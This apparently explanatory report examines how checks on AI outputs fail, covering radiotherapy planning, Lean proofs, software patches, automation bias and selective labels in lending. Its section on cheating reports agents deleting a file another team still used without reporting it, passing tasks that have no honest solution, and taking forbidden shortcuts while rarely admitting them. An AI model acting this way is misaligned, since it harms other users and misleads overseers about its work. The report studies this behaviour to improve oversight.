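Recalculation and phantom measurement miss different errors. In one altered plan, the planning system applied a density to everything outside a structure instead of inside it, which changed one of the target doses by up to 46%. The plan still passed the phantom measurement, because staff copy the beams onto the phantom, so the result doesn't depend on the patient's tissue densities. The recalculation used the patient's scan and gave a gamma pass rate of only 35.7%. In another plan, which had a faulty beam model, the phantom measurement caught an error that the gamma test after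 recalculation missed.

*Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation and phantom QA*, an earlier conference version by Wegener, Abu Rashed and Razinskas, reports that combining the phantom measurement with the comparison of target doses detected all but one of the 30 errors. Measurement also checks whether the machine delivers the plan as intended, which recalculation cannot do.

A more accurate second program can make the check more sensitive, because the clinic can set stricter limits without causing more false alarms. Hoffmann, Linaa and Møller (2025), in *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient-specific quality assurance*, recalculated the plans of 100 patients with an older analytical program and with a Monte Carlo program adapted to the clinic's own machines. They worked out how strict each limit could be if about 10% of plans were to fail it, but did not test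 the programs on planted errors. For the average dose to the target, the limit was 4.5% with the older program and 1.5% with the Monte Carlo program.

With the 1.5% limit and a gamma criterion of 2%/2 mm, 56% of plans failed both tests when checked with the older program and 2% when checked with the Monte Carlo program. The study also revealed a fault in the Monte Carlo check. With the manufacturer's generic model of the machines, the program calculated too low a dose for all five lung plans that used a particular beam. The discrepancy disappeared with the adapted model.

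### When the scan is synthetic

Recalculating the dose requires a map of tissue density, taken from the scan. Metal fillings and crowns can cover an ordinary CT scan with bright and dark streaks, which makes the densities unreliable. A scan with megavoltage X-rays has far fewer streaks, but only some treatment centres have a machine for it.

*Validation of Synthetic Megavoltage Computed Tomography (MVCT) for Dose Calculation in Radiotherapy* (Corso, Martinel and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network that turns an ordinary scan into a synthetic megavoltage scan. For 19 patients with dental implants, the researchers calculated the dose of the same treatment plan on the synthetic scan and on a real megavoltage scan. The average differences in the dose measures were at most 2% of the prescribed dose, and the average gamma pass rate was 94.3% at 2%/2 mm. Three of the patients had been in the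 network's training data, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

One patient had a pass rate of 88.7%, below the usual threshold of 90%. Corso and colleagues write that in practice a medical physicist would review such a case before treatment. But they could calculate the pass rate only because this patient also had a real megavoltage scan, which the synthetic scan is meant to replace. A clinic without the real scan would know how well the network did in the study, but could not use this test to find a patient for whom it did badly. Recalculating the dose with a second program would not help, because that program would use the same synthetic densities.

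### Why contours are harder to check

Physics determines the dose for a given scan and set of beams, and both programs try to calculate it. Contours have no comparable reference. Experts draw the same organ differently, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) calls manual contours only a surrogate for the truth. A system's agreement with manual contours on past patients is evidence only of how it performs across a population. Zhu and colleagues warn that current systems still sometimes draw an organ in the wrong part of the body.

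According to the Royal College, only review by a clinician can catch such a one-off failure. In September 2023 the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence approved nine providers of automatic contouring on condition that a professional reviews the contours before use. Whoever approves the contours is responsible for their use.

The reviewer's error rates therefore matter, and they can be high. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues tested an automated contouring and planning process at the points where people had to intervene. Staff found most of the errors at some key steps, but none when they uploaded and approved the contours. The people who did this step had no training in checking contours.

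Trained reviewers can also become less careful as they get used to a system. The Royal College calls this *automation bias*, a tendency to favour the system's output even when there is evidence against it. In *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (2025), which covers 1,255 patients at one institution, the share of automatic organ contours that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40% over 18 months. The audit links changes in editing to new versions of the software, changes in local practice, and less editing where it made no clinical difference. Growing automation bias could also raise this share, so the increase alone does not show whether review got worse.

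The nearest equivalent to a recalculation for contours is to have a second AI system draw them and flag large disagreements. *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system* tested this approach, mostly on contours that people had deliberately made wrong, and concluded that experts must still review every contour. Another method is to look for contours that are unusual compared with earlier ones. In *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024) used 490 sets of accurate head and neck contours to develop a program that does this. But such a program may flag a correct contour of unusual anatomy and miss a wrong contour of ordinary size and shape.

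### How much automatic contours change the dose

Many contouring errors may make little difference to the treatment. Mody (2026), in *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*, measured their effect in 100 patients, 70 with photon plans and 30 with proton plans. For each patient, a script that imitated the clinic's planning process made one plan using manual organ contours and another using a commercial tool's automatic contours of eight kinds of organ. Mody then compared the doses that the two plans gave to the organs, using the manual contours to define the organs in both cases.

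The median difference was 2.0% for photons and 2.6% for protons. The estimated risks of a dry mouth or swallowing problems changed by a median of at most 0.3 percentage points. The script's plans on manual contours also differed from the clinic's original plans, by a median of 1.0% for photons and 1.5% for protons, so the script's imperfect imitation of the planners had an effect of a similar size.

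Some individual differences were much larger. In one patient, the average dose to a salivary gland under the jaw differed by 84.9%. The automatic contour of that gland overlapped poorly with the manual one, with a Dice coefficient of 0.42 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). But in another patient, the two contours of the same gland did not overlap at all, and the dose differed by only 0.5%. Two automatic brainstem contours overlapped well with the manual ones, with Dice coefficients of 0.83 and 0.81, but the doses differed by 5.3% and 28.1%. The effect of a contour error on the dose depends on where the error is relative to the beams, so neither the median effect nor the overlap is enough to identify which patient needs a correction.

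The study also used tumour contours drawn by humans, so it provides little evidence about the effect of an AI system outlining the tumour incorrectly. Such an error could leave cancer cells with too little radiation.

### What the guidance asks for

The main international guidance is *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024), from the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). It makes 19 statements, each graded as recommended or highly recommended. It covers quality assurance of treatment delivery for individual patients. It also covers training, validating and testing AI models, making them available for others to verify, and quality assurance when a model changes.

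The Royal College gives more detailed advice on contours. Before using a system, a team from several professions should test it on local data that represent the clinic's patients. In daily use, reviewers should follow a structured procedure, prioritise areas where the dose matters most, and have time in their job plans for the work. The clinic should keep monitoring the system for falling performance and its staff for automation bias. Local testing matters because contouring performance can differ significantly between software packages and between patients, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantitative Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence*.

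Standards are still developing. An AAPM (2025) report advises physicists on how to independently validate manufacturers' "black box" systems. According to ASTROnews (2026), a task force of the American Society for Radiation Oncology is working on recommendations for evaluating AI tools and assuring their quality.

### 78 patients in Groningen

The University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands combined several of these safeguards when it introduced AI-based planning for proton therapy. Between March 2023 and June 2025, van Bruggen and colleagues considered it for 99 patients with oropharyngeal cancer. They left out 17 for practical reasons, such as missing consent to share data or having no trained planner available. Another four got fully manual plans because of difficult anatomy, including dental fillings. The remaining 78 were treated with AI-based plans.

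Each of these patients' plans went through several checks. A planner spent about two hours trying to improve the plan, and compared the organ doses with the predictions of a separate, simpler statistical model. The team calculated whether the tumour and lymph nodes would still get enough dose in 28 scenarios with small errors, for example in the patient's position. Finally, an oncologist, a planner and a physicist went through the plan slice by slice. The study lists no independent dose recalculation.

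The reviewers accepted all 78 plans, although only 68 met every clinical goal. In the other ten, between 97.5% and 97.9% of the tumour or lymph node volume got the required dose, just short of the 98% goal. The reviewers therefore used their own judgement when a plan narrowly missed the written goal.

The population-level evidence comes from comparing the plans as a group before and after the planners' changes. The number that met the goal for the tumour rose from 71 to 73, and the number that met the goal for the lymph nodes rose from 61 to 69. The average estimated risk of moderate or severe swallowing problems fell only from 15.9% to 15.5%. Van Bruggen and colleagues conclude that the unadjusted plans might be good enough for many patients.

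For every fifth patient, 16 in all, a planner also made a full manual plan for a blinded comparison. All 16 manual plans met every goal, compared with 14 of the AI-based plans. But the AI-based plans gave less radiation to the parotid salivary glands (an average of 15.8 Gy, compared with 16.9 Gy) and a lower maximum dose to the spinal cord. The researchers found no other significant differences. Sixteen comparisons are reassuring about typical quality, but they could easily miss a rare bad plan among the other 62 patients. The comparisons also used AI-based plans that a planner had already improved.

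The acceptance rate of 100% is weak evidence that the review works well, because the team would have had the same rate if it had approved every plan without looking. In an earlier prospective study of the method, reviewers found 13 of 15 plans acceptable, so they do sometimes reject one. But unlike Wegener and colleagues, the Groningen team planted no errors, so nobody knows what share of bad plans the review would miss.

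Fourteen months into the study, the hospital also installed a new version of the planning software and adjusted the AI system's settings, so 51 patients had plans from the old version and 27 from the new one. Van Bruggen and colleagues suggest that, as trust in the system grows, a manual comparison for every tenth patient might be enough. This would save work, since a full manual plan takes one to two days. But at the study's pace, the hospital would make a comparison only about every three and a half months, so it could take longer to notice that an update had made the plans worse.

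## When does a wrong output pass its check?

Recalculating the dose of a radiotherapy plan can't reveal a wrong contour, because the second program uses the same contours as the first. Checks on proofs and computer programs have the same weakness when the specification leaves out something people wanted. A wrong output can also pass because the system made many attempts or learned to exploit the check. A person or another AI model checking the output may also make the same mistake as the system.

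### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof matches a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean will accept a proof that one exists. This is because division in Lean must return a number, and Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. *ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of Lean proofs, lists such default values among the ways a checked theorem can miss the intended claim. It also describes a submission with 21 checked theorems, none of which helped to prove the main one.

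Experts make mistakes in formal statements too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent research papers in Lean by hand (*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, 2026). They reviewed every statement themselves, then had AI models check them, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. One of these theorems gives an upper bound for a positive quantity, but the bound contains the logarithm of a number that can be 1, which makes the bound zero.

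AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean sometimes make mistakes that human reviewers miss. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), most human reviewers considered 47 of 59 translated statements faithful to the original. A later check in Lean showed that one of those 47 was unfaithful because it assumed a stronger kind of convergence than the source.

The rate was much worse in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which used Lean to judge answers to mathematical problems written in ordinary language. Based only on one person's audit of 45 examples, it estimates that about 43% of the statements Lean proved were faithful to the problem. For a problem whose answer was 129, Lean had proved that some number greater than 125 equals 129, and the same proof would work for 130.

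Some of these mistakes are easy to detect. If Lean accepts two different answers to a problem that has only one, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tried this check on a large set of translated problems. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%, so at least one in nine statements with an accepted answer was suspect. But the method can't detect a mistranslated statement that still has only one answer.

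### Programs that pass their tests

Software tests specify what a program should do on particular inputs, and usually don't cover most others. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each issue, and the patch counts as a solution if it passes tests from the project's developers.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write additional tests, which rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

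In one task, the agent had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts every password to text first. Their test used only the password "secret", and 25 patches that skipped the conversion passed it. Those patches would fail if the password were stored as a number.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives another example from Django, in which changing one function also requires changing a second function that processes web links. The original tests check only the first function, so a patch that leaves the second unchanged passes.

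Adding tests can also make correct patches fail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that in an early version of the SWE-ABS tests, 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that a patch could pass only by matching some peculiarity of the developers' own fix. Yu and colleagues corrected or removed these tests before the main evaluation, but some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be acceptable.

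It is often unclear whether a patch is right. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 passing patches, of which 68 failed when the auditors ran all of the developers' tests. The auditors also compared each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix and found suspicious differences in 260. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. In another study, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. In such cases the specification is only partly written down, so someone would have to decide what the software should do before anyone could write a better test suite.

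### What happens when a system keeps trying

A common way to use an imperfect check is to let an AI system make many attempts and submit one that passes. One attempt is right and accepted with probability (1 − e)(1 − r), and wrong and accepted with probability ea. The probability that the check accepts it at all is therefore

s = (1 − e)(1 − r) + ea

If the attempts are independent, the check rejects all N of them with probability (1 − s)^N. Otherwise the system submits an accepted output, which is right with probability (1 − e)(1 − r)/s. The probability that it submits a right answer is the product:

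S = ((1 − e)(1 − r)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula in a different notation. Suppose that 99% of a system's attempts are wrong, and that the check accepts 1% of wrong answers and every right one (*e* = 99%, *a* = 1%, *r* = 0). Then the check accepts 1.99% of all attempts (*s* = 1.99%).

| Attempts | A right answer appears | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted |
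|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 50% | almost 0% |

With 100 attempts per run, a right answer appears in 63% of runs, but the system submits a right answer in only about 44%. Half of all submitted answers are wrong, however many attempts the system makes. More attempts mostly mean that fewer runs end without an answer, and a wrong answer may do more harm than none. For 99% of submitted answers to be right, the check would have to accept only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers.

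A proven bound on a check's error limits the chance that any wrong output in a batch will pass. For example, if Freivalds' test accepts each wrong matrix product with probability below one in a million, the chance that any of 100 wrong products passes is below 0.01%, as long as the checker draws new random bits each time.

Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes, because some problems are harder than others. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a right answer for 96% of the problems, but they did so for only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. On a problem that a system can't solve, a check with *a* = 1% will still let a wrong answer through in 63% of runs with 100 attempts.

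The false acceptance rate can also rise when the system gets better. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming tasks, using an extended set of tests to find out which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. All of these models are old, but the pattern is plausible for newer ones, since a strong model's mistakes are more likely to involve unusual cases that the tests don't cover.

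A system that sees the test results can search for a passing output more efficiently than one that guesses afresh each time. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two older models revised their patches after running AI-written tests. Across the two models, the number of patches that passed these tests rose by 44. The number that passed them but failed the benchmark's hidden tests rose by 27, so wrong patches made up most of the increase.

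### When experts review whatever passes

For new mathematical or scientific results there may be no reliable automatic check, so an expert has to read every candidate that a weaker check lets through. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many candidates the experts must read for each valid one they find. In the notation used here, the number is

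1 + ea / ((1 − e)(1 − r))

Valid results are rare and valuable, so Nie and colleagues set a limit on *r* and try to make *a* as low as possible. In their method, OSVerify, a language model first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller parts of it. The model then checks several times whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

With *r* limited to 5%, a simple vote among repeated judgements let through 64% of the wrong solutions to a set of research-level problems, while OSVerify let through 42%. If 1% of candidates were valid, the experts would have to read about 68 candidates for each valid one after the simple vote, and about 45 after OSVerify. Averaged over three benchmarks, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid candidates for review by 46%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the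 rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for the comparison. On the other hand, they deliberately used weak models.

OSVerify, run with stronger models, found errors in all 11 mathematical papers from OpenAI that it checked. Human experts confirmed the errors, but the papers' main conclusions still held after corrections.

### Cheating on the task

A system may also pass a check in a way its users would object to. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the tracker's 25 scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. The result would have passed a check that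 measured only free space.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan chose, so they are better evidence of the differences between models than of how often each one cheats in daily use. With differences this large, two systems with the same score on an automatic test could deserve very different amounts of trust.

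One way to measure cheating is to set tasks that have no honest solution, so that any model that passes must have cheated. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic modified benchmarks in this way, according to NIST, the US standards institute. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. But in Gray Swan's newer test, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. So training can apparently reduce cheating even as capability increases.

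On tasks that do have an honest solution, detecting cheating requires examining how the agent worked. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a language model read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. Asking the agents is a poor substitute. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts, and that they described these as wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards.

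### Why a good check can appear to get worse

Developers need to keep measuring their checks because their systems change. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that one natural way of doing this becomes unreliable as the system improves. In this method, developers take a check that covers only part of a task, such as the format of an answer, and judge it by whether the whole output was successful.

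A common score for such a check is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random successful output above a random failed one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a check recognises the right format perfectly, and let q be the share of failed outputs that have the right format but fail for another reason. The check ranks every success above the badly formatted failures, but it can't distinguish successes from the other failures, so

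AUC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

In one experiment, a model had to solve school mathematics problems and put each answer in a box. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98%, and q rose from 0.16 to 0.96. By the formula, the AUC of a perfect format check would fall from 0.92 to 0.52. The AUC of the actual check fell from 0.919 to 0.506. The check could still recognise answers without a box almost perfectly, but the model now rarely left out the box.

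A developer who sees such a drop might retrain the check on new outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this with designs for heart-signal software, using a check meant to reject designs that were too slow or needed too much memory for the device. When they retrained it to predict whether the whole design was successful, its AUC for recognising unsuitable designs fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91, and the share of selected designs that broke the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

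Retraining with labels for the right property did less damage but could still make the check worse, because the improved system produced few unsuitable designs to learn from. Adding designs from before the improvement to the training data prevented this. The checks in this study were small and simple, and the researchers did not retrain a large language model as a checker. But the calculation applies to checks of any size, and it suggests that developers should keep a collection of old failures and test each check on the kind of error it should catch.

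### People who trust the system too much

Automation bias can affect even experienced specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Right rating when the suggestion was right | Right rating when the suggestion was wrong |
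|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A hospital that relied on them to catch the system's errors would therefore miss many, and could not tell this from their accuracy when the suggestion was right.

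In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI's answers better when the AI explains them, using tasks such as questions from a law school admission test. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the error rate *r* fell but *a* rose. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, conclude from Bansal's work that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the person can judge when to rely on the AI.

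Some explanations help people catch wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI gave an explanation that made its answer easier to check. Such an explanation works somewhat like a certificate, because the person can follow the marked path and see whether it hits a wall. An explanation that merely sounds reasonable doesn't make the answer easier to check.

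### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models can check far more outputs than people can, but their error rates are often high. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models judged written proofs that human experts had already graded. The models' balanced accuracy, which is 1 − (*a* + *r*)/2, ranged from about 77% to 88%, so the two error rates added up to between 25% and 47%. The models were not the newest, and their accuracy also depended on the wording of the instructions.

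The models made some of their mistakes the way a careless human reader would, by repeating a flawed step and approving it, or by silently supplying a missing argument and treating the proof as complete. One instruction made use of the second kind of mistake by having the model repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial.

Asking several models to check an answer helps less if they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about 51% of them. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges' mistakes had been independent.

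Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On a set of difficult science questions, however, a majority vote reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Whether more judgements are worth adding depends on how much their errors overlap on the task, which a trial on outputs with known answers can show.

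*M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematical texts into Lean, relies on a human expert to decide whether formal statements are faithful. It uses model reviewers only to sort the statements, because the reviewers may make the same errors as the model that wrote them. But people and models can catch each other's mistakes. For example, AI found 11 faulty statements that Browning and colleagues had already reviewed.

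Whether a check catches an error also depends on how the model searches for it. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers had missed the mistake, as had recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 12 rounds of review.

### Can review keep up?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the main limit on what the economy gains from AI will be people's capacity to verify its work. In the paper's theoretical model, the cost of automating tasks keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verification depends on scarce human time and experience. Companies then have an incentive to use unverified work, because they keep the profits while society bears much of the risk. The number of good reviewers may also shrink,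 since people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that AI is taking over. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI would create false confidence if both systems miss the same errors.

Even in software, it can be hard to tell whether review is keeping up. If a company's developers used AI to make twice as many code changes, and the share the company later reverts (undoes) stayed the same, that would be some evidence that review can cope with the extra output.

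But if the number of changes doubled and the share reverted stayed the same, twice as many changes would be reverted. Developers also have to notice a problem before they revert a change, and some errors stay hidden for a long time. The patches that failed to convert Django passwords would cause no trouble until someone used a password that wasn't text. If reviewers became less careful, the share of changes with such errors could rise without affecting the share reverted.

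Software is also a favourable case, because automatic tests do part of the checking and developers can usually undo a change. Catalini and colleagues expect the worst problems in long, high-stakes tasks whose results people can't easily check, so good results in software would not refute their argument.

But the assumption about costs doesn't hold everywhere. People had to read only two lines of Mathlib to know what the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis proves, and computers did most of the remaining work. The cost of verification therefore depended mainly on computing power, which also makes automation cheaper.

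For ordinary software, a company could measure the effect of faster output more directly by having experts thoroughly examine a random sample of changes accepted before and after the increase. This would also reveal errors that nobody had yet noticed in use.

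## Which outputs cannot be checked one at a time?

Given enough time, experts can usually tell which changes to a program are faulty. For some other outputs, spending more time on a single case would not help. The evidence may not exist yet, a decision may have prevented it from ever existing, or "right" may only have a meaning across many cases. For others, people could collect the evidence, but doing so would take as much work as redoing the task, leave experts still disagreeing, or put someone at risk.

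### The loan that nobody granted

A lender can find out whether its scoring model judged an applicant correctly only if it grants the loan, and then only months or years later. If it refuses, the applicant has no chance to repay, so the lender never learns whether the model was right. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't observe whether that person would have come to court if released.

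*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved some applications at random.

| Applications | Number | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the usual process | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejected | 18,047 | unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

The accepted loans made applicants look much safer than they were. Monedo had accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the groups are otherwise comparable, roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted. The others would have repaid, but there is no way to tell from the data which people they were.

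Random approval is an expensive way to gather evidence when two-thirds of the loans go bad, and it shows only how refused applicants would do as a group. When the lender refuses a particular applicant, nobody finds out whether that refusal was a mistake.

Collecting more data in the usual way does not show how a model performs on cases whose outcomes are hidden. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are visible for a quarter of a population, and half of those outcomes are bad. One model predicts good outcomes for everyone, and another predicts bad ones. On the visible cases, both are wrong half the time. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second for 87.5%. If they are all bad, these error rates are reversed. Any number of further records from the same process would fit both possibilities.

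An analyst can narrow the range by assuming that hidden cases do not differ much from visible ones. Suppose the odds of a bad outcome among the hidden cases are between half and twice the odds among the visible ones. Then between a third and two-thirds of the hidden outcomes are bad, and the first model's error rate is between 37.5% and 62.5%. The analyst has to defend this assumption because it does not come from the data.

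Retraining can make the problem worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of applicant, so the decision-maker sees outcomes only for that type. These outcomes are all good, so retraining on them pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

### A 30% chance of rain

One day's weather can't show whether a 30% chance of rain was the right forecast, just as one woman's health after five years can't show whether her 3% cancer risk was right. A single day can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. One day does provide a little evidence. If another forecaster had said 60%, rain would double the odds that 60% was right rather than 30%, and a dry day would shift those odds the other way by almost as much.

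The natural test is calibration, which requires rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) shows that calibration is not enough. Where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, although anyone who had noticed the pattern could predict every day correctly. Checking only the odd-numbered days would expose the problem, because it rains on all of them or none, but this stricter test still uses a set of days.

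Some kinds of fairness can also be checked only across a set of decisions. If a lender accepts 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, no single refusal shows that difference. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that acceptance rates can be calculated from the decisions alone. Comparing how the decisions turn out for each group is harder, because it requires the outcomes of people the lender refused.

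### Does each person have a true probability?

A forecast for a particular day or person may have no true probability to check it against, not even one that is hard to find. Dawid's example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can look up the death rate among men of Sam's age, among those who smoke, or among those who smoke and exercise. Sam belongs to all three groups, and their rates will generally differ. Adding more details eventually narrows the group to Sam alone, and it does not obviously make the rate settle on a final value.

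The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that a probability is a model's prediction and always depends on how the model describes the event, so this is not really a problem. On that view, Sam can have several probabilities, none of which is the true one.

Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting with forecasts for individuals and testing them against groups. The forecasts must be calibrated on every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts must eventually agree almost exactly.

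This finds the true probabilities only in the limit of an endless sequence. A forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of people and still pass, so Sam's risk could be 1% or 90%. Also, no general method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. Still, if a forecaster's earlier predictions have passed many tests, people can have limited confidence in the next one.

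*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examines how good a predictor can be if nobody can recover individual probabilities. Suppose it is already determined which half of all patients will survive, but no feasible calculation can identify them. Nobody could distinguish this world from one in which a fair coin flip decides each patient's survival, so predicting 50% for everyone is as good as any feasible prediction can be.

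Their definition compares real outcomes with simulated ones. For a random person i, let o be the real outcome, and let õ be an outcome drawn at random with the predicted probability. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* if, for every test T in an agreed collection,

|P(T(i, o) = 1) − P(T(i, õ) = 1)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. For example, T might return 1 if a patient has diabetes and died within five years. If 20% of patients have diabetes and half of those died, T returns 1 for 10% of the real records. If the predictor gave every diabetic a 30% risk, T would return 1 for only 6% of the simulated records. The gap is 4 percentage points, so the predictor fails if ε is 1 point.

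The strength of the guarantee depends on what the testers may see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival:

1. The board sees patients' files with real or simulated outcomes.
2. It also sees the program's prediction for each of these patients.
3. It can ask the program about any other patient.
4. It can read the program's code.

A predictor of moderate size can pass at the first two levels, the second of which is closely related to calibration within many groups at once. At the last two levels, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, a predictor may have to be vastly more complex than the tests. A program could therefore pass an audit of its past predictions but fail one in which auditors can query it. Dwork and colleagues take this as an argument for letting auditors query the risk tools that courts use.

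### When two good models disagree about one person

People can contest individual probabilities even though these may be unknowable. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to use a disagreement between two models to improve at least one of them. Suppose one model gives a large group an average risk of 20%, the other gives it 40%, and 38% of the group turn out to have the condition. This refutes the first model for that group. Adding 18 percentage points to its predictions there corrects the average and reduces its squared error. Squared error can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of such corrections the two models must nearly agree about almost everyone.

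The procedure guarantees that the models agree about almost everyone, but not that their predictions are true. Roth and colleagues discuss the objection that this agreement does little for Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree. The reply is that so few people are in this position that an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to them.

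Such disagreements are common in practice. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using synthetic records based on real patients. The models differed in statistical method, how the tumour was measured and which hospital supplied the data. They did well on average, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93.

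The middle 95% of the models' estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 for one patient. With a 10% threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority's decision about a patient. Training on 10,000 patients instead of 400 hardly changed this.

The procedure from Roth and colleagues might remove some of this disagreement, but only if both sides accept the same data. Hospitals that measure tumours differently would first have to agree on the measurements. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that a model's usefulness across a population is enough to justify using it, as long as doctors consider the uncertainty about the individual when they discuss treatment.

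### Reading every mammogram twice

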